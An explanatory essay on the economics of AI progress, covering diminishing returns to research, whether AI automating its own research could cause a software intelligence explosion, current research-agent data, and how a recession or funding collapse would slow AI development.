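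Every value in the table is above zero, so AI research seems to get harder as algorithms improve. Beyond that, the estimates are weak. Dividing one growth rate by another can mislead when growth is uneven, as AI progress has recently been. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that an outside review found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate of threefold efficiency growth also comes from data that end in 2023, before much of the growth in staff and chips that Cunningham and colleagues compare it with.

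### Why β and λ are hard to tell apart

When research effort and efficiency both grow at a constant rate, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the data. For example, if effort and efficiency both triple every year, setting λ and β to 0.4 fits perfectly, and so does setting them to 1. With the higher values, research gets harder more quickly, but adding more of it also helps more. These effects balance, so progress continues at the same rate.

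The value of β affects the forecast only when growth in research effort changes. If effort stopped growing, efficiency would rise another 18-fold over five years with a β of 0.4, but only 6.5-fold with a β of 1. If effort suddenly doubled, progress would speed up by about a third with a β of 0.4 and would double in speed with a β of 1. Forecasters most want to know about changes like these, but they can't tell from a smooth history which outcome to expect.

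In practice, growth is never perfectly smooth, but the variation may be too small to help. In the Bloom team's data for the US economy, research effort and TFP have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues use a rule of thumb for how much information remains to tell β from λ:

useful observations = actual observations × (1 − correlation²)

The 67 years of US data are therefore equivalent to only about three observations. When Erdil and colleagues fitted both exponents to those data, they estimated β at 5.4 (standard error 2.5) and λ at 1.3 (standard error 0.8). Ten years of AI data with the same correlation would be equivalent to half an observation. The chess data are more informative because testing and efficiency rose and fell at different times.

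In AI, it is also hard to tell how much staff and computation each contribute, because the two have grown together. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate their effects by studying how companies responded to changes in their relative price, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computation and compare what they achieve. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many people, twice the computation, or both. Managers could be wrong, but we might still learn more from their guesses than from another year of smooth growth.

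### Borrowing β from another field

With so little evidence, a forecaster might borrow β from a field with a longer history. The best-known values are 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the US economy (3.1 in the published version of the Bloom paper). The table shows how much algorithmic efficiency would rise over five years under each value, if it is now tripling every year and λ is 1.

| β | Research effort keeps tripling each year | Research effort stays fixed |
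|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (chips) | 290 million-fold | 41-fold |
| 1 | 243-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 3.4 (US economy) | 7-fold | 2.4-fold |

The two borrowed values give forecasts that differ by a factor of about 40 million if research effort keeps growing, and by a factor of 17 even if it stays fixed.

Neither the β for chips nor the β for the economy fits AI's record. If research effort tripled every year for long enough, efficiency would grow by a factor of 243 a year with the β for chips and 1.38 a year with the β for the economy. Most estimates of the actual factor are between 2.5 and 10.

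The borrowed values fail partly because β depends on the unit of measurement, which differs between transistor counts, TFP and saved computation. Both values also assume a λ of 1. If λ in AI is closer to the 0.39 from the chess data, the borrowed values will give the wrong forecast even if the fields are otherwise alike. It is safer to use pairs of β and λ that reproduce AI's recent growth, and to accept a wide range of forecasts whenever research effort departs from its past trend.

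### Are AI researchers working on too few ideas?

In the idea production function, 10,000 researchers who all refine the same kind of model count the same as 10,000 who try many different approaches. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that the difference matters because breakthroughs often combine existing ideas. If everyone joins the winning approach, fewer alternatives will be available for the next breakthrough.

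One study analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It measured how concentrated the field is by taking the most distinctive keywords from each paper and calculating a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient was flat until 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Over the same period, AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to more than 55%. Researchers moved between broad areas of computer science roughly 919,000 times, and 54% of those moves were into AI.

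Lu and colleagues also tracked the nouns in the papers' abstracts as a rough measure of ideas. The number in active use grew after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that started the boom in deep learning, and again after the Transformer. Each time, the number later fell below the level where it had seemed likely to settle, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. It has started to fall again since large language models took off in 2022, although Lu and colleagues say there are too few years of data to be sure.

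Another study also finds that the field has narrowed, but it casts doubt on the sharp break in 2017. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the words and technical terms in pairs of papers and finds that computer science papers have been growing more alike at an almost constant rate. The trend began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021.

The narrowing also doesn't necessarily mean that AI researchers have become less adventurous. When AI grows from 40% to 55% of computer science, AI terms will become more dominant across the field even if AI researchers study as wide a range of topics as before. Nouns are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a new method can be described in old words. The papers also leave out unpublished work at AI companies, where much of the most important research now happens.

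If thousands of researchers are duplicating each other's work, λ should be low, and companies would gain less than they expect by hiring more people. There is no sign so far that the narrowing of research has slowed AI down, since capability scores and pretraining loss have both improved faster in recent years. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient while an approach is still working. They worry about what happens when it stops working, because estimates of β and λ from the Transformer's successful years would not show how long the field might take to find a replacement.

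## What changes when AI does part of the research

In the models so far, research effort grows because companies hire more people or buy more computers. If AI systems can do research, effort also grows whenever somebody improves those systems. Better software then does more research, which leads to better software. λ and β again determine whether this loop keeps speeding up progress or fades.

### When progress feeds on itself

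Let A be the algorithmic efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort S rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S in the idea production function gives

growth of A = α × A^λ × A^(−β) = α × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement raises the growth rate. If λ is smaller, progress slows. If they are equal, software keeps improving at a constant rate without any more people or chips. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes 12 and λ is 1, using values of β from the earlier estimates for AI.

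| β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 |
| 2.7 | 12 | 39 | 127 | 412 | 1,337 |

With a β of 0.6, the doubling times shorten so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 50 months. That is impossible, so some limit the equation leaves out would have to stop them first. With a β of 1.2, progress slows gradually, but software still becomes 32 times as efficient in under seven years. With a β of 2.7, the feedback loop has little effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a photocopier also speeds up the engineers who design the next one, but by far too little to keep the process going.

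We can roughly check the condition with the shortcut described earlier, which estimates λ/β by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. By this measure, λ exceeds β if AI software has improved faster than research effort has grown. Effort has roughly tripled each year, and most estimates of the annual gain in efficiency are between 2.5-fold and 10-fold, which implies a ratio close to 1 or above it. But the shortcut can overestimate λ/β, as it did for the chess program Stockfish.

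The number of AI researchers also may not rise in proportion to efficiency. According to a footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, shrinking a model so that it takes half as much compute to run requires about four times as much effective training compute. The number of copies would then rise only with the square root of A, and the loop would accelerate only if λ were more than twice β. But a company could use the efficiency gain to build smarter AI researchers instead of more of them, and in some fields the best researchers achieve hundreds of times as much as their colleagues.

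### Can more researchers replace computation?

AI researchers, like human ones, need computation to test their ideas. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that researchers account for a third of research effort and computation for experiments for the rest. If the chips for experiments are fixed, research effort rises only with the cube root of A, and progress accelerates only if λ is more than three times β. By the shortcut above, that would require efficiency to grow 27-fold in a year when effort tripled. Only MIRI's figures for catching up with existing models are that high.

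This calculation assumes that adding 1% more researchers always raises research effort by a fixed percentage, however few chips are available. The true effect depends on how easily researchers can replace computation, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The next table shows how much research effort rises when a company adds AI researchers but no computation for experiments.

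| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace computation) | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 1 | 2.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 (easy to replace computation) | 3.0-fold | 126-fold |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could not raise research effort by more than half without more chips. They could eventually make up for almost any shortage of chips if the elasticity is 2, by thinking harder about which experiments to run.

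Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from the records of four leading AI companies. In one version of their model, researchers could easily replace computation. In another, which accounted for researchers needing bigger experiments as the leading models grow, they could hardly replace it at all. The second, more pessimistic version seems more realistic if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the most important algorithms of the past decade save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. A researcher limited to small experiments might have missed how useful those algorithms were.

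The stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and chips can run both experiments and AI researchers. The table below compares the yearly efficiency gain that this growth could sustain in the long run with and without AI researchers. It assumes that λ and the elasticity are both 1 and that researchers again make up a third of effort.

| β | Human staff doubles every year | AI does all the researchers' work |
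|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.8-fold | 6-fold |
| 0.6 | 5.5-fold | 88-fold |

Both values of β are too high for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, but in both cases AI systems that do research make progress much faster. So AI can greatly speed up its own development even if the feedback condition fails, as long as companies keep adding chips.

### Unautomated tasks and training time

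Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, a 40-hour project takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would only work twice as fast. Any speed-up beyond that has to come from the tasks that AI does badly.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a note published by the nonprofit METR, argues that this implies each researcher achieves more than twice as much, if the code is as good as before, although others at METR disagree. If coding is half of the job and the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest is 1, the gain is 2.8-fold. A commenter on the note raises the possibility that faster coding lets a team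 test many more ideas but find good ones only about as often as before.

Training also takes time. If a run lasts four months, a company can train at most three generations of models a year, however fast its AI researchers work. It can shorten the runs by accepting a smaller improvement from each one. If algorithms become four times as efficient, for example, it could halve the length of a run and still use twice as much effective compute as before. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has argued that retraining would therefore slow an acceleration without preventing it. Companies can also improve a model's tools or prompts without training a new model.

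### Forecasts of a software explosion

Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a later model, Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that λ/β was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. If λ/β is log-uniformly distributed over that range, it has a 58% chance of exceeding 1.

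*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, similarly puts the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even. In its scenario with a feedback loop, algorithmic efficiency rises 8-fold a year for a decade, compared with 2-fold a year without one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is plenty of room for such gains, because language models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood.

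Ege Erdil expects progress to take longer than MacAskill and Moorhouse do, although they rely partly on his and his colleagues' estimates of λ/β. In *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines* (2025), Erdil argued that adding researchers can't easily make up for a shortage of computation for experiments, and that AI still lacked many abilities it would need to take over all human work. The three therefore disagree more about the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation, and about the tasks AI can't yet do, than about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

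*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a November debate between Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that even the lower probability calls for serious planning.

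Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the returns to parallel effort as a critical and overlooked influence on whether such an explosion happens. Studies of the economy often assume a λ of 1, which is a less serious problem when research grows by 4% a year than when it might grow a thousandfold.

### What AI research agents do now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents finish tasks its researchers give them. In October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

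Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement might come from changes in which tasks researchers handed over to agents.

According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), each researcher now uses an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per day, up from 0.5. This figure measures the agents' running time, so it isn't equivalent to adding 5.7 researchers. People still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with an agent.

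OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 40% of the people on their team or 30% of its computation. If either loss would reduce research equally and the elasticity of substitution between people and computation is 1, people account for about 41% of research effort, and the agents raise total effort by about 23%. Even if research depended on people alone, the answers would mean that agents multiply research effort by at most 1.7. These are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest a much smaller effect than the growth in agents' working hours does.

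#### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

METR (2026) found that its latest trial of how much AI speeds up programmers was unreliable because many developers did not want to work without AI, even for part of the study. Those who refused were probably among the developers AI helped most, so the trial would tend to underestimate the speed-up.

METR's November review of Anthropic looked at how fast the company's models were improving. Their capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in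 that conclusion.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence. A low λ or scarce computation would easily explain the gap between individual and company-wide gains. With a λ of 0.4, for example, research effort has to rise almost sixfold to double the pace of progress.

The review is the best public evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't check most of it, because Anthropic removed much of what METR found most informative. The scores also come from tasks that are easy to verify, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. A single rise in the growth rate doesn't show that λ exceeds β, because the first useful research agents would have raised it either way.

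Other measures show less acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. METR's analysis of Anthropic included unreleased models, so public scores may catch up later.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of tasks that AI can do in real research. OpenAI's figures support this, since its agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person a few hours. But real tasks also depend on unwritten knowledge about a company's systems, some of which agents could learn without becoming more capable in general.

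### More output from scientists

Mathematics is the clearest example of AI producing important research outside its own field. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The "Off Switch" Debate* (Shapira, 2026) describes the conjecture as 80 years old. OpenAI has also published AI solutions to long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory.

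Such work needs no laboratory or patients and is easy to check. It shows that AI can produce ideas that people failed to find for generations, but a biologist with an equally good idea for a drug would still have to run trials.

When AI speeds up the early stages of research, testing can become the bottleneck. If a laboratory comes up with twice as many hypotheses but can't run more experiments, its backlog of untested hypotheses grows. The laboratory still gains if AI helps it choose better ones to test.

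*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received almost five times as many citations, while the range of topics that scientists studied collectively shrank by 4.6%. Some of the gap in papers and citations probably existed before these scientists used AI, because productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner.

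More papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of medical papers that found one invented reference per 277 papers in early 2026, up from one per 2,828 in 2023. They also report that novelty and disruption have not risen with output, but the studies they cite for this appeared between 2011 and 2023, too early to measure the effects of current AI. There is little evidence yet on whether AI raises or lowers the number of breakthroughs.

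### From more research to more growth

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They apply the idea production function to technology as a whole, with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. In normal times, research effort that grows 4% a year supports TFP growth of 1.25% a year. For TFP to grow ten times as fast, effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at once, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It would then have to grow 40% a year to offset the faster fall in research productivity. Over ten years, effort would increase about 600-fold in total.

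In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By their equation, that yields more than three hundred years' worth of progress. Technology in general falls far short of the feedback condition, since 0.75 is far below 2.4. The forecast therefore depends on AI software and the supply of chips continuing to add research effort.

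They accept that experiments, equipment and clinical trials would slow progress. The logarithmic equation described earlier allows for tasks that AI researchers have to do one after another. Under that equation, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises growth only 13-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If ideas do get harder to find, a tenfold speed-up is no longer assured.

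MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could use simulations and existing data, design far better experiments, and eventually run them with robots. They also argue that fast progress in fields such as computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. This second argument may hold for the total number of discoveries, but it is less convincing for economic growth, because better software can't replace a house or a hip operation. As the products that improve quickly become cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on those that improve slowly, which lowers average growth.

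#### What if research isn't the bottleneck?

The Economic Innovation Group argues that even many more good ideas might not raise growth much. It relies on Fort and colleagues' finding that most of the decline in firms' growth was in the part that patents don't explain. Possible causes include slow diffusion of ideas, politically connected firms that keep out competitors, and slower labour force growth, which one study links to a long decline in the startup rate. Using AI to invent more would not remove these obstacles.

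How much growth additional ideas produce depends on whether the obstacles to using them waste a share of ideas or limit the total number used. If firms use only half of all inventions, ten times as many inventions still produce ten times as much growth. But if a regulator has enough staff to examine only fifty drugs a year, ten times as many candidates would at best let companies submit a better fifty. The economy has both kinds of obstacle, and limits on the total matter more as the number of ideas rises.

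Outside research, AI could also help a small manufacturer adopt methods its larger rivals already use, or prepare the evidence a regulator needs. Erdil and Matthew Barnett have argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work rather than research. The Economic Innovation Group accepts that AI may raise growth by making some goods and services cheaper. Laws that protect established firms would be harder to get around with AI, because changing them takes political agreement.

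Daron Acemoglu's forecast, cited by Castellacci and colleagues, is much lower. He expects AI to add 0.66% to TFP over a decade, whereas a century of progress in that time would more than triple it. He counts the savings from AI taking over existing tasks but doesn't include a large acceleration of science, so the two forecasts differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

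## What a recession or funding cut would do to AI progress

Forecasts of rapid AI progress depend on companies continuing to spend more on chips and research. A general recession could stop this by cutting sales and profits across the economy. So could a collapse in AI investment, which would start with investors deciding that AI won't earn back what it costs. Either could happen without the other. An oil shock could shrink the economy while AI companies keep building, and lenders could stop funding AI companies while other businesses do well.

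An AI collapse would be hard to contain, though, because the spending is now so large. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes a November speech in which Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described two ways a collapse could reduce output. Companies would invest less, and investment is part of GDP. Shareholders would also be poorer, so they would buy less.

### How companies pay for AI

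Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026 and more in 2027. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing.

Until recently, these companies could pay for all their investment with cash from their operations. A Reuters analysis reported in Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* finds that the four and Oracle took in $542.9 billion from their operations in the first nine months of 2026 and invested $556.9 billion. This was the first time their investment exceeded their operating cash in data going back to 2011. They also cut share buybacks by 83%.

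Borrowing fills more and more of the gap. *AI Debt Risks Mount* (Zeng) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that debt pays for about a third of the largest cloud companies' investment in 2026. Firms issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Seven large firms have also taken on more than $3 trillion of obligations that do not count as debt, including leases that have not started yet, guarantees, and contracts under which a firm pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. The $3 trillion is a maximum and is not discounted for payments due years from now, so it isn't comparable with ordinary debt.

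Smaller companies often borrow with the backing of larger ones. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic secured more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips without buying them. A separate company borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which benefits when Google's chips sell, has promised to cover much of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't, which is also the last to be repaid.

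### What would change within months

The table gives the likely effects of each kind of shock.

| | General recession | Collapse in AI investment | When it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up funding | Fewer first investments | A deeper fall, worst for companies that need more chips | Within months |
| Salaries and jobs | Slower hiring | Lower pay and job cuts | Within months |
| Experiments | Little change | Fewer, as labs save chips for customers and large training runs | Within months |
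| Training runs | Little change | The next run is no larger than the last | After a year or so |
| Data centres | Companies postpone some new projects | New projects stop, but builders finish most of those under way | After about two years |

An AI collapse could hurt start-ups in other fields too. Howell and colleagues cite a study by Richard Townsend of venture funds that had invested heavily in information technology before the dot-com crash. After the crash, these funds were more likely to abandon their companies in unrelated fields, such as biotechnology.

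AI developers and small cloud companies also depend on their suppliers for money. Cloud giants and chipmakers have invested more than $100 billion in them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. The smaller firms use the money to rent or buy chips from the same investors. These sums are small for the investors but critical for the recipients. Borrowing is already getting more expensive for some of the smaller firms. The yield on bonds issued by the cloud company CoreWeave has risen from 9.67% at issue to 15%, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры*.

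Pay can fall quickly too, especially when part of it is in shares. But lower pay doesn't by itself reduce research, which shrinks only if people leave or lose their jobs.

Existing contracts protect experiments and training runs to some extent. A developer that has leased chips for five years owes the rent even if they sit idle, so it will keep using them. It might move some chips from experiments to serving paying customers. It could also protect its next big training run by doing fewer experiments, since final training runs use only a small share of research computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that developers could keep training computation growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. New models would then keep improving for a while, but fewer experiments would mean fewer new ideas later.

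Data centres respond last to a recession or funding cut. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and lenders often commit the money before construction starts. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet, Google's parent company, has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. Computing capacity would therefore keep growing for a year or two after investors lost interest. Some cloud companies would have chips that nobody wanted at the old price, so any developer that still had money could rent them cheaply. There would be plenty to rent, because the leading developers do not use most of the world's AI computation, as Epoch AI notes.

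### Forecasts with slower growth in computation

Growth in computation could slow even without a crash. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that each tenfold increase in scale would add about a year between planning a project and using it, because companies have to build power stations and chip factories as well as data centres. If so, a developer on course to have a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment in 2030 would get it around 2035.

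The most detailed forecast of what a slowdown would do to AI capabilities uses METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute. They also assume that algorithms improve according to the idea production function, with computation for experiments as the only input. In the long run, then,

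growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training computation + λ/β × growth of computation for experiments)

The 0.45 means that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. The estimate comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. If both kinds of computation grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Adding human researchers to the equation changes this result little. If staff numbers keep growing as before, halving the growth of computation slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

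Whitfill and his co-authors then applied the rule to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which computation grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under those projections, AI agents reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agents have to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them must come during the slow period. The delays are also longer if extra computation helps less at larger scales, and the Llama and Qwen data gave weak evidence that it does.

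The dates are already outdated, because companies have raised their spending plans a great deal and METR found that Anthropic's models had begun to improve almost twice as fast. The rule behind them is more useful, but it is based on a period when computation and time horizons both grew smoothly, so we can't tell from the data how much one caused the other. It also assumes that AI researchers cannot make up for scarce computation. If they can, the delays would be shorter.

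### An illustration: two years of flat spending

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and computing performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Higher spending therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth in computation, and better performance per dollar accounts for the rest.

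Suppose spending on computation for training and experiments stops growing for two years, while chips keep improving at the same rate. Computation then grows by only 49% a year. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year. It might keep tripling, or it might slow because research effort, which had also been tripling, now grows only as fast as chips improve. The table, which is an illustration rather than a forecast, sets both β and λ to 1 in the cases where research slows.

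| Over two years | Training computation | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Equivalent progress on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 25-fold | 9-fold | 225-fold | 24 months |
| Flat spending, algorithms unaffected | 2.2-fold | 9-fold | 20-fold | 13 months |
| Flat spending, fewer experiments | 2.2-fold | 4.4-fold | 10-fold | 10 months |
| Spending halves and stays there, fewer experiments | 1.1-fold | 2.7-fold | 3-fold | 5 months |

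Even with flat spending and fewer experiments, effective compute rises tenfold, so AI would still improve a good deal, but after two years it would be about 14 months behind. With a β and a λ of 0.4, which fit the old trend equally well, the delay would be about 13 months. Whitfill's rule gives 18 months, because under it algorithmic progress slows immediately. The row with unaffected algorithms probably understates the delay, since some algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs.

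If spending then resumed its old growth rate from the lower level, the delay would widen to about 17 months and stay there. A β above zero helps algorithms catch up only if research effort returns to its old path, which it wouldn't in this case.

A mild recession would slow AI progress far less than flat spending would. In ordinary recessions, research has fallen only a few per cent below trend. Spending on AI training normally grows about 11% a month, so even holding it 10% below trend would put AI only about one month behind. Holding spending flat would leave it 71% below trend after one year and 92% below after two.

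The example would be less severe if companies kept their annual spending on new chips constant, rather than their spending on training and experiments. The new chips would add to those already installed, so total computing power would still roughly quadruple in two years.

### Earlier collapses

AI research has lost much of its funding twice, in periods researchers call AI winters. In the 1970s the British government cut its support after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and the US defence research agency became less willing to pay for open-ended work. In the late 1980s the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and companies lost interest in expert systems, programs that followed rules written by specialists.

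Researchers still had important ideas when AI funding was scarce. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor, in 1997. But inventing such ideas took little computation, and they became far more useful as computers got faster. Computers then improved regardless of AI because other customers were paying for better chips, whereas AI developers now pay for much of that progress. The AI winters are therefore decent evidence that researchers would keep having important ideas after a funding cut, but poor evidence of how fast models would improve.

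The dot-com bust is closer in scale. The Federal Reserve compares today's data-centre boom with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, and Barr says the data-centre boom may soon be larger. According to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*, the financial historian John Turner calls such episodes "useful bubbles" because investors can lose money while society keeps the railways or cables. US productivity growth stayed fast until about 2005, several years after the crash.

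Chips lose their value sooner than railways. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, a dollar will buy about seven times as much computing power in five years. A commenter on Todd's newsletter argues that a bust would slow AI more than the dot-com bust slowed the internet, because AI progress has depended on growing investment. The illustration above supports this for the first few years, unless AI systems can take over enough of the research.

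### Could AI investment withstand a shock?

The biggest spenders are much richer than the telecoms companies of 2000. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left in the third quarter after paying for its investments. When it sold $25 billion of bonds, investors offered to buy about $115 billion. Customers are also paying for AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI.

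Rivalry between governments could also keep money flowing into AI. IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026) describes how the United States supports AI infrastructure through policy and strategic investment, while China builds up its own chips and models. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a US crash could benefit China in the long term, which would give Washington a reason to step in. But the US government would struggle to replace private money on the present scale.

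However, a handful of companies do most of the spending, and their finances are linked. The Federal Reserve thinks that large firms' support for smaller ones could help the system absorb losses, but that the large firms may have much more at stake than their debts suggest (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). Some lenders are already reluctant to take on more AI risk. Moody's warns that weaker borrowers may struggle to replace loans that fall due in 2027–29 (iAfrica, *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*).

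Barr worries less about direct losses, because debt still pays for a limited part of the boom. Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computation. That conclusion relies on deals investors made while they were enthusiastic. A large technology company could also survive a crash comfortably and still decide to stop guaranteeing another company's chips.
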